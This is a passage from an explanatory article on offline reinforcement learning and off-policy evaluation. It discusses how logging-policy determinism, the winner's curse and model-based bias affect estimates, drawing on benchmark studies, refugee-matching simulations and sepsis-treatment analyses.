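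Passing through any gate erases the effect of the first action, so a trajectory is informative only if the logging policy continued at every step. The logging policy tends to repeat its most recent gate. It continues with probability 1/3 at the first step and, if it has not yet used a gate, with probability 2/3 at each later step. The share of informative trajectories with H steps is therefore

(1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2)

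The best possible method needs 43 trajectories to tell the two environments apart 90% of the time when each trajectory has four steps, and 143,982 when each has 24. If the trajectories came from the policy under evaluation, seven would be enough at either length.

The log looks excellent by ordinary standards, because every action always has a propensity of at least 1/6 and each lane accounts for at least a third of the visits at every step after the first. But IPW would weight an informative trajectory by exactly the reciprocal of the share above, so no estimator can avoid the multiplication here. If the state also recorded whether the agent had ever used a gate, the problem would be visible, because agents that had never used one would be rare.

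The result concerns evaluation with hidden states, and its logging policy explores a great deal. Hidden states are therefore a separate obstacle from nearly deterministic logging, though medical records could have both. A doctor's choice may depend on earlier observations that were not recorded in the chart.

### One improvement step instead of many

Early experiments confirmed that the problem was serious. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on several Atari games, using a log from a single policy for each game. The methods did worse than the logging policy. The methods that performed best had stable value estimates, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions ranked first.

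Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, then found that a much simpler approach worked surprisingly well. It estimates the action values of the logging policy and improves on that policy once, while staying close to it. The targets use the action that the logging policy actually took next:

target = r + γ Q̂(s′, logged next action)

These targets don't include a maximum, so an estimate that is too high by chance can't inflate them in the same way. This method beat the published results of repeated improvement on a large portion of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and was less sensitive to its settings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the weaker results of repeated improvement to noise in evaluating policies other than the logging policy, and they argue that repeated optimization makes the resulting errors worse.

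In the left-or-right example, the one-step method values the right side at about 0.52, because the logging policy nearly always takes the usual action there, so the method correctly goes left. But in the five-step example, a single improvement with no constraint would still lose 0.50, because the final choice at each step is greedy. The constraint therefore matters as well as the number of improvements.

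Improving the policy only once can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the right side instead had just two actions, a usual one that succeeds 52% of the time and another that succeeds 90%, and the logging policy took the better one in 10% of its visits. With 1,000 records, we could estimate the better action well. But the one-step method would value the right side at the logging policy's average, 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.90 ≈ 0.56, so it would go left and lose 0.28. Fitted Q-learning would go right.

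### Learning from wrong rewards

Staying close to the logged data can matter more than having correct rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline methods can learn good behavior even from wrong rewards, because their conservative design keeps them near the logged behavior.

The one-step running example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone reverses the rewards by mistake, so that each success counts as 0 and each failure as 1. The usual action now has an average reward of 0.48 and an LCB score of 0.46. Even an alternative that failed all ten times scores only 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38. The LCB rule therefore still takes the usual action, which is truly the best, while the greedy rule almost always switches to an alternative.

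In this case, the good result comes from the logging policy. If the usual action had been poor, the same cautious method would have kept choosing it. Good performance in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a method learned from the rewards, unless the experiment also compares the method with simply copying the logged actions.

### How closely should a policy follow the data?

Recent experiments have measured what happens as methods relax their caution. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied TD3+BC, a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It trains a policy to maximize

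(weight × estimated value) − squared distance from the logged actions

A larger weight allows the policy to move further from the log. The experiments used nine simulated locomotion tasks from D4RL, with four runs of each setting. TD3+BC had an average score of 66.6 with weights up to 1.5 on the paper's scale. The average fell to 41.9 for weights between 1.5 and 10, and to 19.3 for weights between 10 and 40. In that last range, two-thirds of the combinations of task and weight averaged below 20.

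Choi and colleagues also tested a chain of policies in which the first stays close to the log and each later one stays close to the one before it. A chain of four scored 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 in the same three ranges. The next actions in the targets come only from the first policy, and each policy gets only a quarter of the total weight.

This design keeps the targets cautious while letting the final policy move further from the logged actions. Consistent with this, the first policy's measured actions were closer to the logged ones than TD3+BC's were, and the final policy's were further away. But these measurements don't show that the value estimates were more accurate. Tying all the later policies to the first one worked about as well on average, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on tying each policy to its predecessor.

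### Logs from deterministic policies

Most standard datasets come from policies with some randomness. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) argues that real logs often have less randomness. The researchers trained policies of varying skill to control simulated robots, made each policy's actions fully deterministic, and mixed the data from two, four or ten policies.

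The table shows normalized scores averaged over the twelve datasets with moving robots and the six with a robot arm. Each dataset's score is an average over five runs.

| Method | How it uses the log | Moving robots | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Lowers estimates for actions unlike the logged ones | 24 | 59 |
| TD3+BC | Penalizes distance from logged actions | 35 | 69 |
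| OptiDICE | Estimates occupancy ratios and reweights logged actions | 78 | 74 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | Computes targets from logged actions only | 81 | 84 |

The two methods that avoid evaluating unlogged actions did much better on the moving robots. We would expect this if extrapolation were the main problem, but tuning may explain part of the gap. IQL's settings varied by robot, while TD3+BC used the same balance between value and closeness to the logged actions throughout.

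Wang and colleagues also let training adjust how strongly OptiDICE is constrained to stay close to the data, which raised its average score on the moving robots from 78 to 88. No fixed form of this constraint worked best everywhere. They found that making the logging policies less random can substantially lower each method's performance, and that common measures of a dataset's quality and exploration can't reliably identify the logs where this happens.

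Unlike a log from a single deterministic policy, these mixtures still have some variety, since two policies may act differently in the same state.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied scheduling problems, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible, and found that performance depended more on coverage of state-action pairs than on the quality of the logged schedules. Random schedules could therefore be useful training data. The paper attributes this to two features of scheduling: rewards at every step match the final objective exactly, and all solutions have the same number of steps. Many other tasks have neither feature. In a game that ends at the first serious mistake, for example, random play might never reach the later stages.

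### The largest comparison so far

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on 114 datasets, using 162,864 trained policies. No method was best overall. ACT, which imitates short sequences of logged actions, did best on continuous control tasks. On Atari, a method that copies only the trajectories with the highest rewards did best, and plain copying came second. CQL came third on Atari but last on continuous control.

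The ranking depended heavily on where the data came from. IQL did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and ACT on data from people. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 continuous control datasets, a method other than the overall leader came first on both of their summary measures 20–25% of the time.

In the study's rankings, copying the logged actions, which needs no value estimates, is a strong competitor when the log is good. Earlier comparisons often ranked it near the bottom, partly because of poor tuning. The study groups datasets by source instead of varying how much each logging policy explored, so its rankings don't directly show which method is safest on a nearly deterministic log.

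Tuning made a large difference for the other methods too. On the study's scale, 0 is the average return of random actions and 1 is the average return of the logged trajectories. In a test of six methods in 25 environments, a typical policy scored 0.47 with the standard settings of a popular software library and 0.70 with settings based on what had worked in other environments. Full tuning for each environment raised the score to 0.93, still slightly below the average return of the logged trajectories.

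Omi and colleagues needed about 200 training runs for each method and dataset to reach 0.93, and they scored every resulting policy over 100 episodes in a simulator. A hospital with only its own records can't compare candidate policies this way.

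## Can the same log show whether the chosen policy is any good?

An analyst will want evidence that the new policy is better before replacing the logging policy. The log can provide that evidence only if it has enough records where the logged action matches the one the new policy would take. If the logging policy was nearly deterministic, the log has few such records for any policy that often departs from the usual action.

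### Reused and held-out records

The greedy policy chooses actions because their logged rewards are high, so if luck raised those rewards, scoring the policy on them inflates its score too. In the running example, the analyst sees an average gain of 0.12 over the usual action, but the policy actually loses 0.10. Using IPW on the same records doesn't solve this problem.

The standard remedy is to split the log at random, learn the policy from one part and evaluate it by IPW on the other. An action that was lucky in the learning records has no tendency to be lucky again in the held-out ones. With correct propensities and support for the policy's actions, the held-out estimate is therefore unbiased:

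E[V̂_held-out(π̂) | learning records] = V(π̂)

Bastani and colleagues (2025) prove that this still holds if the learning method also uses the held-out states, as long as it never uses the held-out actions or rewards.

Suppose the analyst splits the running example's log in half, so each half has 5 records of each alternative. The greedy rule then switches if any alternative succeeds at least 3 times out of 5. It makes this bad choice 98% of the time, compared with 84% with the full log.

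Rare exploration also leaves little data to detect a bad choice. With 5 held-out records, the chosen alternative's estimated success rate is correct on average, at 0.40, but has a standard error of 0.22. In 32% of cases, the alternative again succeeds at least 3 times out of 5, which seems to confirm the switch. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 130 held-out records of the chosen alternative. At a propensity of 0.001, that requires holding out about 130,000 records in total.

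The policy's overall value is easier to check if there are many states. With 1,000 equally common states and 10,000 records for each, the held-out half of the combined log would contain about 4,900 records of the alternatives that the greedy policy chose. The estimate would have a standard error below 0.01, small enough to show that the policy's value was about 0.40, not 0.52. But this check would require 10 million records, and it would not show which individual choices were wrong.

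### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. A common formula is

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the IPW weight of record i. For a policy that always takes one alternative in the running example, ten records have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 0. The effective sample size is (10 × 1,000)² / (10 × 1,000²) = 10. The table compares this with other policies on the same 10,000 records.

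| Policy to evaluate | Records with a positive weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| The logging policy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always the usual action | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Usual action 90% of the time, one alternative 10% | 9,910 | 924 |
| Always one alternative | 10 | 10 |

Holding out half the log halves all these numbers. Unequal propensities can reduce the effective sample size further. If nine of the ten matching records came from a period when the alternative's propensity was 0.0019, and the tenth came from a period when it was 0.0001, the effective sample size would be only 2.1.

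An estimate can be untrustworthy even when the effective sample size is large. A policy that takes the usual action 90% of the time and a never-logged action the other 10% has an effective sample size of 9,900, because the formula leaves out the part of the policy that the log can't evaluate. That missing part can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1.

### When a model fills in the missing rewards

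With so few matches, many analysts use model-based evaluation, in which a predictive model fills in the rewards missing from the log. Bastani and colleagues (2026) surveyed a decade of articles in the journal *Management Science* and found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with exactly the same model that had produced it. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

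The survey covers only one journal, and its search used titles and abstracts, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Nor does it show that the reported gains were false. Many of the papers didn't defend their method. Those that did usually gave one or more of these reasons:

- The model was accurate on held-out records, stable when refitted and well calibrated (its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies).
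- The logging policy assigned actions at random.
- The type of model was flexible enough to represent the truth.
- The analysts used separate data to train one model for learning the policy and another for evaluating it.

To see why all four together can still fail, let R(s,a) be the evaluation model's prediction minus the true mean reward. Then

average model-based estimate = V(π̂) + average of R(s, π̂(s))

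Using separate samples to learn and evaluate the policy keeps random errors in the evaluation model from affecting which actions the policy chooses. But if both models overestimate the rewards of the same actions for a systematic reason, the policy will tend to choose those actions and the evaluation model will overestimate the policy's value.

Bastani and colleagues first show how this can happen when the model has the wrong shape. Suppose the action is a dose between 0 and 1. The true reward rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. The log contains unlimited, noiseless data on doses chosen uniformly at random. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.995. The line explains about 96% of the variation in rewards.

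The line keeps rising, so the policy picks a dose of 1. The predicted reward at that dose is 0.995, but the true reward is 0. A second sample gives the same line and the same false prediction. The model is accurate overall because the doses it gets wrong make up only 1% of the log. The logging here is uniform, so the analyst could expose the error just by checking the logged rewards for doses close to 1.

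In the other construction, the log is nearly deterministic and the model can represent the truth. Almost all refugees go to location B, and the rest go to location A. Each refugee has a characteristic x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average outcome is bx at either location, where b is positive, so targeting has no value. The model includes x and a second feature that equals x at location B and 0 at location A, so the two features are almost always equal in the log.

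The analyst fits the model by ridge regression, which minimizes

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

The penalty, a form of regularization, stabilizes the estimates. Giving x the whole coefficient b would be correct, but giving each feature b/2 fits the log almost as well and halves the sum of squared coefficients from b² to b²/2. The model then correctly predicts bx at location B but wrongly predicts bx/2 at location A. Refugees with a negative x appear to do better at A, so the policy sends them there. The predicted gain is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, and the true gain is zero. An evaluation model fitted to a separate sample splits the coefficient the same way, so it repeats the error.

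The error depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the amount of data from A. Suppose A receives 0.1% of refugees and the log is unlimited. With λ = 0.064, the coefficients are about 0.49b and 0.48b. With λ = 0.0001, they are about 0.92b and 0.08b, and the false gain falls to about 0.03b. A real log is finite, so weakening the penalty would also make the predictions for A noisier.

### The refugee-matching dispute

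Resettlement agencies assign refugees to locations with limited capacity. Researchers have proposed making these assignments with models that predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location. Published evaluations of such methods have estimated employment gains of 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues tested the evaluation method on simulated refugees in a setting where no gain was possible.

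The simulation had 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for training the models and 1,000 for testing the assignments. Each refugee's chance of employment was the sum of a personal part and a location part. Since every location was full, reassigning refugees changed who had a good chance of finding work but not the expected number employed. The simulated logging policy assigned locations at random in realistic proportions.

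Even so, the original matching study's method, which used gradient-boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones), estimated gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Evaluating the policies with models retrained on resampled data did not reliably remove the bias. The false gain from a penalized regression stayed as large as before, while the false gain from boosted trees shrank but was still substantial.

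IPW was right on average but too noisy to be useful. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would have gone to the location the new policy recommended. With an employment rate of 34%, an average over 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues call this a "medium data" problem, meaning there is enough data to fit a convincing model but not enough to check the policy without a model.

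The simulation shows that the method can produce large estimated gains where none exist, but not that the real matching policies were ineffective. Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the matching researchers, who then produced new estimates from actual resettlement records. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the assignments on refugees whose outcomes were not used to train the models. It uses self-normalized IPW and doubly robust estimation, and treats past assignments as close to random.

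The table gives their estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Past employment rates were about 34%. The pooled versions treat all locations with a propensity below 0.01 as one option and assign people among them at random, which reduces the largest weights.

| Method | Original study's assignments | Original, pooled | Updated 2016 assignments | Updated, pooled |
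|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates support a real gain, and the model-based figures are not consistently the highest. But the intervals are wide enough that the original figure could be considerably overstated. Across all their variations, 6 of 30 intervals include zero and another starts at zero. These variations reuse the same records, so they aren't independent confirmations.

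They suggest that their models may have avoided the winner's curse because regularization pulled predictions toward the average, which would understate the differences between locations. In the two-location example above, regularization instead created a difference that didn't exist, so an analyst can't assume that regularization makes predicted gains conservative.

### Sepsis treatment

Matching is much harder when decisions come in sequence, because a patient counts toward the evaluation of a deterministic policy only if the doctors made every decision the policy would have made. If doctors agreed with the policy 60% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 0.13% of patients with 13 decisions would match throughout.

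Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 80% of their patients and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had a positive weight, which is how they define effective sample size. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, the number was only 167. The matching patients also had unusually short stays:

| Group | Patients | Average number of four-hour intervals |
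|---|---|---|
| Matching the learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Matching the most common actions | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |

Model-based estimates were less noisy but implausible. The scoring system rewarded survival and discounted later outcomes. The doctors' actual care scored about 30, and a policy with no deaths would score about 50. Estimates for the learned policy reached as high as about 70, which would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

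A self-normalized form of IPW gave another strange result, rating a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. To see why, suppose 80% of patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs and survive 95% of the time. The other 20% are severely ill, always receive drugs and survive half the time. Overall survival is 86%. Only the mildly ill patients' care matches the no-treatment policy, so its estimated survival is 95%, even if every severely ill patient would die without treatment. More data from the same doctors would not correct the estimate.

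Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results, where the no-drug policy scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 repetitions. They argued that the evaluation also favored the AI Clinician, because deaths among very sick patients hardly counted against it when its recommendations differed from what the doctors had done. In a partial reproduction with 5,366 patients, they showed a case where the learned policy withheld treatment for hours despite dangerously low blood pressure.

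Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate used only the healthiest patients, while their own policy gave more vasopressors than doctors did on average. They also objected that the reproduction used a different model and a small part of the original data, and that one patient's chart proves little. The reply shows that the AI Clinician wasn't simply a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients who matched its recommendations were representative. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that where the two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn", and said the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

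Simpler checks can mislead too. Some researchers plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual dose, and take low mortality where the difference is near zero as evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were small, so the curves mainly reflected confounding by severity of illness.

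Repeating the learning process gave a more useful warning. When they regrouped the patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Such disagreement is a reason to distrust a policy, but the two constructions above show that agreement would not prove it good.

Later work has not removed these obstacles. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that its learned policy, like the doctors, gave more treatment to sicker patients. But the policy could recommend vasopressors only in states where doctors had used them, which partly explains the agreement. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still describes a core problem in which the sickest patients are treated differently for reasons that are not fully recorded.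 It argues that actions should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible they are.

### Correcting the estimate after the choice

Splitting a log leaves very little data for actions that have only ten records. Statisticians have therefore developed corrections that use all the data for both choosing and evaluating. One approach, inference on winners, is based on how likely the winning result was, given that the option won.

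Suppose the winning alternative in the running example has 7 successes out of 10 and no other alternative has more than 5. It needed at least 6 successes to win, so the correction compares its 7 successes only with other winning results. The most likely true success rate falls from 0.70 to about 0.61. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval falls from 0.39 to about 0.08, so the log does not establish an improvement over 0.52.

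This corrects the reported value but doesn't change the chosen action. Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods can't find a more effective policy if the learned one is poor. The analyst may decide not to switch after seeing the corrected value, but still won't know which action would be better.

The correction also relies on estimates that would be unbiased without the selection. The average reward of each action in a randomized log meets this condition. According to the 2026 paper by Bastani and colleagues, models that predict the best action for each individual generally don't, because they can be misspecified or regularized. The correction also doesn't remove bias from confounding.

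### Choosing a policy whose gain can be confirmed

Bastani and colleagues propose planning for the evaluation while learning the policy. Their method, inference-aware policy optimization, accounts for both a policy's expected gain over the logging policy and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its held-out IPW estimate. A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

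A small gain can be easier to confirm than a large one. In the running example, always taking the usual action gains only 0.0012 over the logging policy. With 10,000 held-out records, the standard error is about 0.0006, so the expected z-score is 1.9. If one alternative's true success rate were 70%, always taking it would gain 0.18, but the standard error would be 0.26 and the expected z-score only 0.7.

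For two actions, let τ be the true gain from switching in a given state, and η the variance that one record contributes to the IPW estimate of that gain. The policy with the highest expected z-score shifts the logging policy's probabilities toward the better action in proportion to τ/η, until a probability first reaches 0 or 1 in any state. Increasing the expected gain further always lowers the expected z-score.

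Suppose two states are equally common, and in both, the usual action succeeds 52% of the time and an alternative succeeds 70% of the time. The logging policy takes the alternative with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.001 in the other. The most confirmable policy always takes the alternative in the well-explored state but takes it only about 1% of the time in the other. The table compares the results for 10,000 held-out records.

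| Policy | Expected gain | Standard error | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confirmable | 0.082 | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Always the alternative | 0.171 | 0.188 | 0.9 |

The most confirmable policy gives up more than half of the possible gain because the analyst can't verify the rest from the log. These calculations use the true success rates. In practice, the analyst has to predict τ and η from separate training data, so the winner's curse can still inflate the predicted gain. The held-out test then shows whether the gain is real.

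Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a randomized trial of 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. They trained the models on 474,667 people and tested the policies on another 203,429. The models predicted that sending each person the message predicted to work best for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The IPW estimate of the increase on the held-out data was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

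An inference-aware policy had about the same estimated increase, which was significant at the 95% level. It chose at random among several messages for about half of the people. Another policy, which stayed much closer to the original random assignment, had about half the increase, but this was significant at the 99% level. However, the paper identifies these two policies by their held-out results, and the significance levels don't account for choosing among several policies. For practical use, the paper recommends fixing the balance between gain and confidence in advance.

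They also simulated refugee matching with three levels of possible benefit. When no assignment could help, none of the inference-aware policies produced a significant gain. When the possible benefit was small, the gain from the policy with the highest predicted value was not significant, but similar gains from inference-aware policies were, at up to the 99% level. With a medium benefit, the gain from the policy with the highest predicted value was only just significant at the 95% level, while gains from inference-aware policies were again significant at the 99% level.

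The method helps when the log covers some promising choices better than others. With only one state and one better alternative, moving partway toward that alternative reduces the gain and the standard error by the same proportion. In the running example, the expected z-score for the alternative with a 70% success rate therefore stays at 0.7 however small the step, and raising it to 1.96 would take more than 80,000 held-out records.
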